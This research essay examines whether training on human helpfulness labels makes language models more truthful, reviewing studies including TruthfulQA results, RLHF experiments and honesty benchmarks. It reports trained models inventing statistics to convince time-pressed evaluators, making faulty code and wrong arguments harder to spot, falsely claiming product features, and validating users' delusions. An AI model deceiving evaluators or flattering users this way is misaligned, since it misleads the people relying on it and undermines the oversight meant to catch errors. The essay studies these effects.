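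The instructions given to raters could change this order considerably. Anthropic told its raters that the assistant had no internet access, so a rater who remembered this could recognise a claim to have searched the web as false without doing any research. Many assistants now search the web, and a rater who sees only the final text can't tell a real search from an invented one. The rater would need a record of what the assistant did to penalise the false claim reliably.

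## Training experiments: whether helpfulness labels make models more truthful

The raters in these experiments penalised some obvious errors and let many subtler ones through. A model trained on such labels might become more truthful overall, or it might learn which falsehoods raters accept. To find out, researchers have to train a model and check its answers against the facts.

### What TruthfulQA measures

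The most common test of truthfulness is TruthfulQA, from 2021. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories and target falsehoods that models pick up from human writing. For example, many people write that humans use only ten percent of their brains, so a model trained to predict what people write may repeat that claim.

In a multiple-choice version called MC1, each question has one true answer and several false ones. The original method doesn't require the model to write anything. It calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer and gives the model a point if the true one scores highest. Many researchers now show the model all the options and ask it to choose. This makes the test easier to game, because several false options may be rewordings of the same claim, so a model can do well by choosing the odd one out. The test's creators have since made a version with only two options per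 question. Models performed similarly on both versions, so the older scores are probably sound.

TruthfulQA is a hard test for helpfulness labels because it asks about popular myths, which many raters believe too. If most raters believe a myth, their labels would favour the false answer. But the test covers only a narrow range of falsehoods. A model could reject every popular myth and still invent web addresses, or claim to have searched the internet when it hadn't.

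A model can score low because it lacks the facts or because it repeats a myth despite having them, so the test doesn't separate truthfulness from honesty. In 2021, larger models often scored worse because they were better at reproducing popular errors. That pattern has since disappeared, even among models trained only to predict text. Chat models also score well above pretrained models of similar general ability, which suggests that later training makes them more truthful. But developers combine many kinds of data in that training, and may have trained some models on similar questions, so we can't tell from the gap what helpfulness labels contributed.

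### Opposite results from the same public data

In 2022, Bai and colleagues reported that RLHF raised MC1 scores for Anthropic's larger models, and that the improvement grew with model size, up to 52 billion parameters. They linked this gain in honesty to their instructions to raters. They also included scores for models that had seen 50 solved examples, to show that the trained models probably still had much room to improve. Fifty examples mostly show a model what kind of answer is wanted, because they are too few to teach it the facts behind hundreds of unrelated myths. The models therefore probably contained true answers that RLHF hadn't brought out.

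Anthropic trained these models on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together. The harmlessness comparisons may have contributed to the improvement, since some raters had been encouraged to treat confident inaccuracy as harmful. A model trained to avoid dangerous advice might also reject a few health myths even without the helpfulness labels. Bai and colleagues trained other models on the helpfulness comparisons alone and had crowd workers compare their answers, but the TruthfulQA improvement they reported is for models trained on both.

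They also warned that reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers a model is likely to give, which makes tests with a rigid format harder to interpret. MC1 has this problem because it measures the probability a model assigns to sentences it might never write.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used much of the same public data and found the opposite. They trained three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B on about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies (supervised fine-tuning), then trained it on the comparisons, using either a preference model or Rafailov and colleagues' direct method. The models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, when shown all the answer options, fell by an average of 25%.

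Their chart's caption describes the same fall as slight. The two descriptions can both be right if the 25% is relative to the starting accuracy rather than in percentage points, and another of their results suggests that it is. They report a 31% improvement at recognising immoral acts, where the error rate fell from 56.8% to about 39%. That is a drop of about 17.5 points, or 31% of the starting value. If they calculated the TruthfulQA figure the same way, a model that started at 32% accuracy would have ended at 24%, a drop of only 8 points.

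With four or five options per question, guessing would give 20–25%. A small model that falls to this level may have become worse at answering multiple-choice questions, rather than come to prefer falsehoods.

Li and colleagues' other tests suggest that training changed how the models answered questions in general. The models went from agreeing with less than 40% of stereotyped statements to agreeing with more than 80%, a rise the researchers tentatively attribute to sycophancy. The models also got better at recognising immoral acts, but every act in that test was immoral, so the correct answer was always yes. A growing tendency to answer yes could explain both results without any change in what the models treat as true or moral.

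### Imitation and model size

Most of the fall in truthfulness came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the preferred reply in each pair without showing it the rejected one. If both replies contained a false claim, the model was still trained to imitate one of them, mistakes included.

Li and colleagues found something similar with toxic language. On a scale from 0 to 1, toxicity averaged 0.13 in the preferred replies and 0.18 in the rejected ones, but 5.7% of the preferred replies were still highly toxic. Training models to imitate the preferred replies made them slightly more toxic, and then training on the comparisons brought toxicity down again. False claims could follow the same pattern, with the comparisons mildly rewarding truth even though the preferred replies are often wrong. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't count false claims in the replies.

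Anthropic's training had no comparable stage. Apart from context distillation, which Bai and colleagues liken to simple prompting, it consisted entirely of reinforcement learning. This is one reason the same public data might produce opposite results.

Model size may also matter. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered their smaller models' scores on many tests of knowledge and reasoning, but usually improved the scores of their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when they answered without examples. Li and colleagues' four models all had fewer than 13 billion parameters. They expected similar results from larger models because earlier research hadn't found those to be inherently more trustworthy, but Anthropic's TruthfulQA results suggest otherwise.

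*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation that links imitation and model size. It reports that standard training of assistants doesn't make models more accurate and often leads them to state more false facts. One cause is training on new knowledge or unfamiliar text, which can encourage a model to make things up. The replies in HH-RLHF mostly came from a model with 52 billion parameters. A 1.4-billion-parameter model that learns to copy them repeatedly practises stating names and dates it has never learned, and it may keep doing so when it has no reply to copy. This could happen even if every preferred reply were true.

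Lin and colleagues changed both the supervised and reinforcement learning stages to account for factual accuracy. Their models then gave more factual answers and still followed instructions. Training an assistant therefore does not have to make it less accurate, but they had to make accuracy an explicit aim to prevent that loss.

The comparisons themselves can also increase the number of false claims by rewarding length. Suppose each claim a model makes has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. An answer with five claims contains half a false claim on average and has a 59% chance of being entirely correct. With ten claims, the average rises to one false claim and the chance falls to 35%. If raters prefer the longer answer and training doubles the number of claims, the number of false ones doubles too, although each claim is still as likely to be true. A study that counts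 false facts would report a decline in truthfulness, while one that uses MC1 might find no change.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

A model can also stay equally accurate and get better at defending its mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with people who had little time to check. They trained Llama-2-7B to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They gave 35 evaluators the passage, the question and the model's argument, with three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct.

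Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgement about a passage and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had good reason to try to be accurate. But they approved more of the models' answers after the models' training, even though the answers were hardly more often correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
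|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, public votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, human judgements of correctness | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The Chatbot Arena votes are the closest of these to helpfulness labels. A program earned the programming reward by passing the two simplest tests for the problem, without any human labels. The researchers used those tests to imitate their evaluators' habit of writing a few easy tests.

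Training made the models' mistakes harder to see. One trained model invented statistics to support a wrong answer, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed it was right. Arguments for wrong answers also became more consistent. The untrained model had sometimes begun by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Faulty programs became harder to read and passed all the evaluators' tests, whereas those from the untrained model had usually failed the first one.

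When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a serious flaw in that reward. During training, the preference model saw the question, the two options and the argument but not the passage, so it couldn't tell which option was correct. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, which in roughly 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Even before reinforcement learning, it chose option B 88.5% of the time. It had little chance of becoming more accurate, so it could raise its score mainly by arguing more persuasively.

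The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either. They replied that those judges had other help judging whether an argument was correct.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages and a newer Llama model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passages.

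The votes recorded only which answers people preferred, yet a preference model trained on them rewarded correct answers once its input included the passage. It may have learned from the votes that people prefer answers that fit the evidence, or some of this may have come from its pretraining. Either way, a reward learned from general preferences made a model more truthful without a separate label for truth.

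Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with people. Their trained model still got 28% of questions wrong, and its arguments for those answers may have become more convincing, as they did in the original study. They accept that training on human approval can in theory reward a model for misleading people, and note that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the original experiment shows how often it happens when developers use paid raters.

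### Labels given before and after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a shop where customers can't tell from an assistant's reply whether it is true. The assistant sees a table of the features of three products, while the customer sees at most their prices. The customer asks about a feature, such as 8K resolution on a television. The customer then decides whether to buy and says which of two conversations with the assistant was better.

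The researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but no person took part in the training. Llama-3.1-70B, an AI model, played the customer and supplied about 11,000 comparisons for each task. It judged the answers before seeing whether the product had the feature, so d in the detection model is practically zero. An enthusiastic "yes" also sounds better than a disappointing "no", so the labels should reward a false "yes".

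*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured what assistants trained this way told customers about the cheapest product. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed the product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
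| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant said yes in most cases, regardless of what its information showed. The odds of a false yes about a missing feature rose about sixteenfold. According to the formula for how training magnifies a reward gap, labels that favoured the false answer 63% of the time would be enough to cause this increase at a penalty strength of 0.2.

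The assistant could still distinguish products with the feature from products without it when the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about them. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. Training had therefore made it less honest as well as less accurate.

To measure this, they compared the probability a model assigned to a statement with whether the model asserted it to the customer. Their "Bullshit Index" is one minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two. An honest model scores near 0, and so does a model that reliably asserts the opposite of what it believes, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. A score near 1 means a model's claims are almost unrelated to its beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285.

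The effect was much weaker outside the shop. Liang and colleagues also tested the models on 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, looking for unsupported claims, vague qualifiers, empty rhetoric and true statements meant to mislead. These became about 8–10% more common, compared with 27–58% in the shop. An AI judge counted them, and the people who checked its work often disagreed with one another about what belonged in each category.

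*RLHS* also tested changing when the customer gave feedback. Before the same AI customer compared the conversations, the researchers told it whether its purchase met its requirements. They added no instruction about honesty. An assistant trained on these later labels truthfully told a customer that none of three televisions had 8K resolution, while one trained on the immediate labels claimed that two did.

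Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature and up to 1 if it had the feature at a good price. Buying nothing scored 0.

| | Assistant trained on immediate labels | Assistant trained on later labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
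| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought, so helpfulness labels collected straight after the conversation would have given the more truthful assistant almost no advantage. Labels from the same people a few minutes later would have strongly favoured it, because by then many users of the other assistant had learned that a false answer had led them to buy the wrong product.

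Training on the later labels also seems to have made Llama-3-8B slightly more truthful on subjects other than shopping, the only one it was trained on. Its average score on a group of tests for made-up facts rose from 0.44 before training to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on the immediate labels. Its TruthfulQA score was also higher with the later labels than with the immediate ones.

### Why the results disagree

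The table puts these training experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Source of the labels | Could the judge check the facts? | Size of model | Effect on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Human raters, for helpfulness and harmlessness | Often, but few checked much | Up to 52 billion parameters | TruthfulQA scores rose for large models |
| Li and colleagues | Much of the same data | As above | 1.4 to 7 billion | TruthfulQA accuracy fell, mostly through imitation |
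| Wen and colleagues, passages | Public votes, or human judgements of correctness | No, the preference model never saw the passage | 7 billion | Accuracy hardly changed, but errors became more convincing |
| Chandna and colleagues | Public votes | Yes | A newer Llama model | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |
| Liang and colleagues, immediate labels | An AI customer | No | 7 to 8 billion | False claims became much more common |
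| Liang and colleagues, later labels | The same AI customer | Yes, it learned the outcome | 7 to 8 billion | Assistants became more truthful |

Whether the evaluator can check a claim seems to matter most. Public votes did not improve accuracy when the preference model had no access to the passage, but improved it considerably when the model had access. The AI customer's labels encouraged false claims until the customer was shown how its purchases turned out. The researchers did not have to ask anyone to value honesty in either case.

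Model size can't explain these two contrasts. The shop assistants that became more truthful were the same size as the ones that became less truthful, and both were much smaller than Anthropic's largest model. Size may still help explain why Bai and colleagues and Li and colleagues got opposite results from similar data, but their training stages also differed, and neither group varied size or training stage while holding the other fixed.

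Ordinary helpfulness labels probably fall between the extremes in the table. A rater can often recognise a popular myth or look up a date, but can't wait to see whether a diet works or a legal argument succeeds. The same labels could therefore reward truth on one subject and falsehood on another, and a single TruthfulQA score would not show this.

None of these experiments trains a model on human helpfulness labels alone and then tests whether its answers are true. The closest ones use Chatbot Arena votes, which aren't strictly helpfulness labels. Even training on the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data wouldn't show what happens when raters have no instruction about honesty, because Anthropic's raters had one.

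### Models made by removing refusals

Researchers can test existing helpful-only models directly, though doing so may not fill this gap. In 2026, researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, which train people in AI safety research, tested five of these models. Three were helpful-only versions of Claude: Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4. The other two were Jinx and an "abliterated" Qwen3.5 model, meaning one with the internal activity associated with refusal removed.

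Most of these models, including Jinx, the abliterated Qwen and the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5, validated users who expressed delusions. Someone could easily take this as evidence that a model trained only to be helpful will tell people what they want to hear.

But it doesn't show that raters prefer such replies. The researchers didn't know how most of the five models had been made, so they trained some of their own from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They trained them on examples of compliance with harmful requests, and on mathematics problems to preserve their general abilities. These models became sycophantic too, although nobody had chosen between true and false answers in their training. A model that learns never to refuse a request may also learn never to question what the user believes. If so, the sycophancy comes from training against refusal rather than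 from raters' preferences.

The researchers wrote a set of principles for a well-behaved helpful-only assistant and trained models to follow them. The training reduced many other problems, but the models still often validated delusions, even though part of it was meant to prevent this.

Removing refusals also leaves much of a model's earlier training in place. The researchers asked the Qwen models about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. With reasoning switched on, the original Qwen3.5 followed the Chinese government's line 72.5% of the time and refused to answer 21% of the time. The abliterated version followed that line 96.5% of the time and never refused. It mostly gave slanted answers where the original had refused. The slant came from the original model's training, and abliteration only made it more visible.

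Good habits from earlier training can survive in the same way. Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret when users asked about a harmful reply they had just given, so they had apparently kept some of their earlier values. If a helpful-only Claude corrects a user's mistake, it may do so because of Anthropic's earlier honesty training. The correction is therefore almost no evidence of whether helpfulness labels would have taught it to correct users.

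Starting from a pretrained model would only partly avoid this earlier assistant training. The same researchers trained several pretrained models to follow instructions using only transcripts about harmless mathematics. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, and some often refused harmful requests, even though the transcripts contained no examples of refusal. They had probably learned to refuse in pretraining, since the internet now contains many conversations in which AI assistants refuse requests.

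In many of those conversations, the assistant also corrects the user or admits that it doesn't know something. A pretrained model could pick up these habits in the same way, and labels given without regard to truth wouldn't remove them. To learn what helpfulness labels teach, researchers would therefore have to measure how truthful a model is after harmless instruction training, then train it on the labels and count only the change.

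## Labelling instructions that would separate helpfulness from honesty

To find out what a model learns from helpfulness labels apart from truthfulness, a developer would need labels that don't depend on whether a response is true. It isn't obvious how to get them, because an instruction that stops raters from rewarding truth can easily lead them to reward falsehood instead.

### What the labels should do

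The goal is a truth weight of zero on every kind of question, so that training would not change the starting model's odds of giving a true answer. Raters can achieve this by choosing matched true and false answers equally often or by rating them as equal.

Labels that reward lying have a negative truth weight, and a model trained on them could use accurate information to avoid telling the truth.

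Labels can also reward lying only when the user asks for it. Suppose a hotel owner asks for a fake guest review, and the rater picks the more convincing fake but marks down false answers to ordinary questions. With enough such requests in the data, the two effects could cancel and give an average truth weight of zero. The trained model would still have learned to tell the truth by default and lie on request. Many people might expect that from a helpful-only model, but the average of zero would not mean the model is indifferent to truth.

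### Five candidate instructions

The simplest change is to delete every mention of honesty from the instructions. Anthropic's "helpful and honest" would become "helpful", and its warnings about made-up facts would be removed. But raters would still mark down errors they noticed, as Wu and Aji's experts did.

Raters whose instructions don't mention honesty may also check less, which could push the truth weight below zero. In the detection model from the theory section, raters who catch 30% of falsehoods and otherwise lean towards the false answer (g = 0.5) produce a gap of +0.20. If they catch only 15%, the gap becomes −0.15. The labels would be neutral at some catch rate between these two, but a developer couldn't aim for that rate by shortening the instructions.

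A developer could instead ask raters to judge answers as if every statement in them were correct. A rater who managed this would have no reason to check anything or to penalise a falsehood. If one answer said Australia's capital was Canberra and another said it was Sydney, the rater would have to imagine each answer correct on its own, since both can't be true.

This instruction would still favour false claims when they are more welcome than true ones, as they often are. If a pill cured arthritis in a week, an answer recommending it would be more helpful than one recommending exercise. In the shop that Liang and colleagues simulated, the customer judged claims it couldn't check, and the assistant learned to claim features that the products lacked. Admissions of ignorance would also get lower ratings. A traveller who takes the $317 fare to Atlanta as correct has no use for an honest reply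 that suggests a search engine. The instruction would therefore also need to tell raters to ignore how welcome or specific a claim is and judge only whether it addresses the question.

Developers could also take the decision away from raters by writing a true and a false version of the same answer and labelling them as equal. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, built similar pairs for nearly the opposite purpose, to train a preference model that responds to factuality and ignores superficial features like length and formatting. To make the model respond to qualities like factuality, they had a language model rewrite an answer so that one quality got better or worse and the rest changed as little as possible, then labelled the better version as preferred. To make it ignore superficial features, they placed two answers under a question that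 neither addressed and labelled the pair a tie. Training on a tie pushes the predicted chance of either answer winning towards 0.5. Adding both kinds of pair improved average accuracy on the RewardBench test by up to 5.4%.

For truth-indifferent labels, the developer would use the same rewriting method but label the true and false versions a tie. This doesn't depend on raters' self-control, but the ordinary comparisons would still be in the data and would still reward truth. Suppose the true answer wins 60% of the ordinary comparisons in which nothing else differs, and the developer adds nine ties for each of these. A preference model that can't distinguish the two kinds of pair would learn that the true answer wins 51% of the time. At a penalty strength of 0.2, even that would multiply the odds of a true answer by 1.2.

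Matched pairs also cover only the falsehoods that somebody thought to write. A preference model might learn to ignore swapped capital cities but still penalise invented web addresses. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the added pairs on which an ordinary preference model was unsure or wrong. A developer could similarly keep the pairs where the preference model most strongly favours one version, since those most need to be labelled as ties.

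Raters could also receive each answer with its false claims marked, and score only relevance, completeness and form. This would prevent an answer from scoring higher because a rater missed a false claim. The instructions would need a rule that false claims count towards completeness as much as true ones. Otherwise, truth would still affect the score.

The drawback is that every rater now knows about every falsehood. Suppose raters choose at random when they remember the instruction, but forget it one time in ten and then choose the true answer 95% of the time. The true answer wins 54.5% of the comparisons, a gap of 0.18. Such lapses seem likely, since Hosking and colleagues' workers let irrelevance affect their judgements of fact despite instructions to ignore it. Someone also has to check every claim beforehand, which is expensive, and impossible for claims about a user's boss or cat.

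The remaining candidate doesn't change how raters judge helpfulness. The developer collects a separate label for honesty and removes its effect statistically. More realistically, the label would be for truth, since raters can't see what a model believes. This method is easy to describe for a short list of features. Researchers estimate the weight on truth by regression, as Sharma and colleagues did, and set it to zero when they score new answers.

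Separating helpfulness from honesty would be harder in practice. In HelpSteer2, subtracting the effect of correctness would leave only 12% of the variation in helpfulness. It would also remove some genuine help, because the correctness ratings also cover completeness. Mistakes in the honesty labels would make the advantage of true answers look smaller than it is. A preference model that reads the whole text may also be able to distinguish true from false by itself. If the developer adds a separate term for truth during training and removes it afterwards, the rest of the model may already have learned the same preference from the text.

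The scores also have to stay separate. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 random pairs from the version of UltraFeedback that merges its four scores into one verdict. Two general-purpose preference models matched that verdict on 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs, but a scorer trained on safety data matched it on only 45.2%. Merging the scores had settled a conflict between values, and the merged label doesn't show which value was favoured. The same could be true of conflicts between helpfulness and truth.

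The best plan is probably both to have raters judge each answer as if its own statements were correct, regardless of how welcome they are, and to use matched ties to reduce any remaining preference for truth. The guidelines for HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant and the three HelpSteer datasets contain no such instructions, though some other public dataset may have used them.

### Four answers about a burn

Suppose a user asks what to put on a small burn. The true answer is cool running water, while butter is an old home remedy that doctors advise against. The assistant could give any of these four answers:

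- Water, detailed: "Hold it under cool running water for 20 minutes, then cover it loosely with cling film. The water draws heat out of the skin."
- Water, brief: "Cool running water."
- Butter, detailed: "Spread cool butter on it for 20 minutes, then cover it loosely with cling film. The butter draws heat out of the skin."
- Butter, brief: "Cool butter."

The four answers can be paired in six ways. For each pair, the table gives a conscientious rater's predicted choice under each instruction. These predictions assume that a rater asked for a "helpful and honest" answer looks up the treatment, while one asked only for a "helpful" answer relies on memory.

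| Pair | "Helpful and honest" | "Helpful" | "As if every statement were correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water detailed, water brief | Water detailed | Water detailed | Water detailed |
| Butter detailed, butter brief | Unclear | Butter detailed, unless the rater knows it is wrong | Butter detailed |
| Water detailed, butter detailed | Water detailed | Water detailed if the rater knows, otherwise a guess | Equal |
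| Water brief, butter brief | Water brief | Water brief if the rater knows, otherwise a guess | Equal |
| Water detailed, butter brief | Water detailed | Water detailed | Water detailed |
| Water brief, butter detailed | Water brief | Water brief if the rater knows, otherwise butter detailed | Butter detailed |

A rater who cares about honesty would find it hard to choose between the two answers about butter. The detailed one does more of what the user asked, but it contains more falsehoods and is more likely to convince someone. Anthropic told its raters not to reward false claims, but that instruction isn't enough to decide between two false replies.

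The bottom row separates the instructions best. A rater who knows about burns and judges by helpfulness picks a true answer of two or three words over a paragraph of bad advice, but one who takes every statement as correct has to pick the paragraph. If truth has no weight, the answers differ only in detail, and the paragraph recommending butter is more detailed.

In the right-hand column, the more detailed answer wins whenever the two answers differ in detail, and truth never changes the result. A preference model that learned exactly this would give the two detailed answers the same score, and likewise the two brief ones. But it would learn this reliably only if the developer kept the two pairs marked "equal".

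### The trap of ties

Many preference datasets contain only winners and losers. HH-RLHF is one of them, because Bai and colleagues kept no ties and dropped the weakest preferences. Ties and weak preferences are the most important comparisons for labels that are meant to be indifferent to truth, though dropping them makes sense for most purposes, since a rater who barely prefers one reply tells the developer little about what is good.

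Recording a pair as equal trains the preference model to give both answers the same score, while dropping the pair has no effect on the model. Without the two equal rows, the table has four labels, all favouring the detailed answer. These labels fit a truth weight of zero, but they also fit a preference model that gives detail 3 points and truth 1 point, since it would rank all four pairs correctly. The four labels count slightly against this preference for truth, because it lowers the probability that the model assigns to the label in the bottom row. Together, the two equal labels would count against it about five times as much.

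Dropping ties does more damage when raters disagree, because it leaves only the labels from raters who didn't follow the instruction. If 100 raters are told to compare the detailed answers about water and butter as if every statement were correct, 80 might mark them equal, 15 might choose water because they can't ignore the truth, and 5 might choose butter for some other reason. The table shows what the preference model would learn.

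| Treatment of the 80 ties | Share won by the true answer | Learned gap | Effect on the odds of a true answer (b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 75% | +1.10 | Multiplied by 243 |
| Counted as half a win for each answer | 55% | +0.20 | Multiplied by 2.7 |

If ties are dropped, labels from a group of raters who mostly ignored truth would reward it more strongly than the "helpful and honest" labels in Anthropic's data appear to. Sharma and colleagues' estimates imply that the true answer gets no more than about 56% of the labels in that data.

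Developers can easily keep ties in the data. *SHARD* (2026), a study of safety training, had three Mechanical Turk workers compare pairs of responses to 50 prompts, choosing response A, response B or a tie for helpfulness and again for harmlessness. If the training software accepts only winners and losers, the developer can enter each tied pair twice, once with each answer as the winner. It is harder to stop tired raters from choosing "equal" because it is the quickest option. Including some pairs with an obvious winner, such as a relevant answer against an irrelevant one, would help identify raters who choose it without reading.

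### When a false answer doesn't do the task

For some requests, no instruction can separate helpfulness from truth. If a user asks for 17 × 24, only the correct answer, 408, is helpful. A rater told to treat 418 as correct can't imagine that it is, and a rater told to ignore correctness has nothing of substance left to judge. Similarly, a program that crashes doesn't help a user who asked for one that runs, even if it has tidy comments and sensible variable names, and directions don't help if they lead to the wrong building.

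The burn question is a less extreme case. Butter doesn't help a burn any more than a crashing program helps a programmer, but people can imagine a burn that responds to butter and judge the advice on that basis. They can't do the same with arithmetic. Most practical questions fall between the two, and raters will probably find it harder to ignore a falsehood the more directly the user would act on it.

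A developer could leave arithmetic, code and directions out of the comparisons, but the resulting model would learn nothing from its raters about some of the most common requests. If the developer keeps them and rewards correctness there, a preference model that learns to favour correct sums may come to favour correct claims in general. It would then be unclear whether a later gain in truthfulness came from the helpfulness labels or from the training on sums.

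Fiction is at the other extreme. Raters can ignore truth there without any special instruction, because nobody is misled. If a user asks for a short story set in an Australia whose capital is Sydney, a story that says so follows the request, and one that keeps correcting itself is worse. The same applies when a user asks the model to play a pirate.

Persuasion is less clear, because the text may mislead someone other than the user. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) excluded obvious fiction and silly requests, such as saying that the Moon is made of cheese, but included requests for text that could plausibly deceive an audience. In one of the role-play cases that Hopkins and colleagues took from this test, the model plays a media specialist for a drug company that has recalled a painkiller over possible contamination. Its manager wants the public to think the recall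 was due to a packaging defect, and the model says this when asked.

Hopkins and colleagues count this reply as a lie, but they are less confident in this label than in their others, because a model in character may not be asserting anything on its own behalf. A helpfulness rater who sees the manager's instructions might well prefer this reply to a frank one. If many prompts were like this, the labels would reward lying on request. To measure a truth weight for ordinary questions, the developer would have to separate those questions from prompts like this one.

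### Whether people can make this judgement

Someone could object that people can't judge helpfulness apart from truth. We call advice helpful because it works, so asking how helpful the advice about butter would be if it were true may be like asking how nourishing a plastic apple would be if it were fruit. Raters might give an answer, but they would mostly be judging presentation.

Developers have asked raters for artificial distinctions before, and the best-known case went fairly well. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University had raters rank the same answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, treating each as independent of the other. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The answer that complies should rank higher for helpfulness, because it is more complete and better structured, and the refusal should rank higher for harmlessness.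 Raters learned to call the first answer helpful, though most people would find that strange.

When Dai and colleagues asked raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, the raters agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of harmlessness judgements. When asked for a single overall preference instead, they agreed on 61.65%. Dai and colleagues also checked samples of the raters' work against their own judgement, and the share they approved fell from at least 90% with separate questions to below 80% with the single one. Splitting the question seems to have made it easier, presumably because raters no longer had to weigh harm against help.

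In early discussions with the annotation team, the researchers found that raters could have trouble with "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", and they wrote two guides with examples to explain them. About 200 people applied to be raters, and 70 passed a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answers. A developer who asked raters to make an even less natural distinction would probably need to train them at least as much.

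Dai and colleagues then trained one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm, each on its own set of labels. They trained the assistant to raise its helpfulness score while keeping its expected harm below a limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers to their test prompts had dropped from 53.08% to 2.45%. Ji and colleagues later got better results from separate labels than from a single preference. If truth could have its own label, as harm did, a developer who wanted a model indifferent to truth would leave that label out of the training.

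This precedent doesn't show that truth can be separated from helpfulness as harm can. A recipe for poison can be harmful because it is accurate and complete, so raters can easily see that an answer can be both helpful and harmful. But truth is usually part of what makes an answer helpful. *Safe RLHF* didn't isolate truth either. Its harm categories include misinformation about ethics, law and safety, and its prompt asking GPT-4 to judge the finished models' helpfulness listed accurate information as the first consideration. High agreement between raters wouldn't show that they had separated truth from helpfulness, because two raters who both let truth influence their choices would agree more often.

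OpenAI's 2025 work on confessions shows that a developer can give honesty its own reward. After its main answer, the model writes a second text reporting how well it complied with its instructions, and OpenAI rewards this confession for honesty alone. But OpenAI still judges the main answer partly on correctness, so the method adds a reward for honesty without removing the existing reward for truth.

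The objection is therefore still open. Wu and Aji's experts penalised errors under helpfulness even though they could have penalised them only under accuracy, which supports the objection, but nobody had told them to ignore errors. A small experiment could settle much of this by giving trained raters the matched answers about the burn and counting how often they choose "equal".

### Checking the result

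The first check needs a set of matched true and false answers that the developer has kept out of training. Raters compare them under the new instructions, and the true answer should win half the time, counting ties as half a win. With forced choices, 400 independent judgements give a margin of error of about 5 points. That is too wide, because instructions under which the true answer really wins 55% of the time could easily pass, and training could then nearly triple the model's odds of giving the true answer rather than the false one. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 10,000 judgements.

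The preference model should also score the same pairs, which takes little extra work because it needs no raters. The average gap in score should be close to zero within each subject as well as overall, because opposite gaps in different subjects can cancel out in the overall average. The test should also include kinds of falsehood that didn't appear in any matched pair during training, such as a false claim to have looked something up.

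These checks apply to the labels and the score. To check the trained model, a developer has to compare what it says with what it believes, and can use MASK to do so. Each of MASK's 1,500 examples concerns a simple fact, such as the American poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. Other prompts ask about it neutrally three times, with two further indirect questions if the fact has a yes-or-no answer. An AI judge extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. MASK counts a reply as a lie if it clearly contradicts a consistent belief, so it excludes evasive replies and false statements from a model with no consistent belief. When Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time.

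The test measures accuracy separately, by comparing the model's beliefs with the facts, so an error caused by missing knowledge doesn't count as a lie.

Testing a model's honesty before and after it trains on the helpfulness labels would help show whether the labels reward honesty, discourage it or do neither. A single score can't show this, because it also reflects the model's other training. Ren and colleagues found lie rates in early 2025 ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, but each company had used its own mixture of training.

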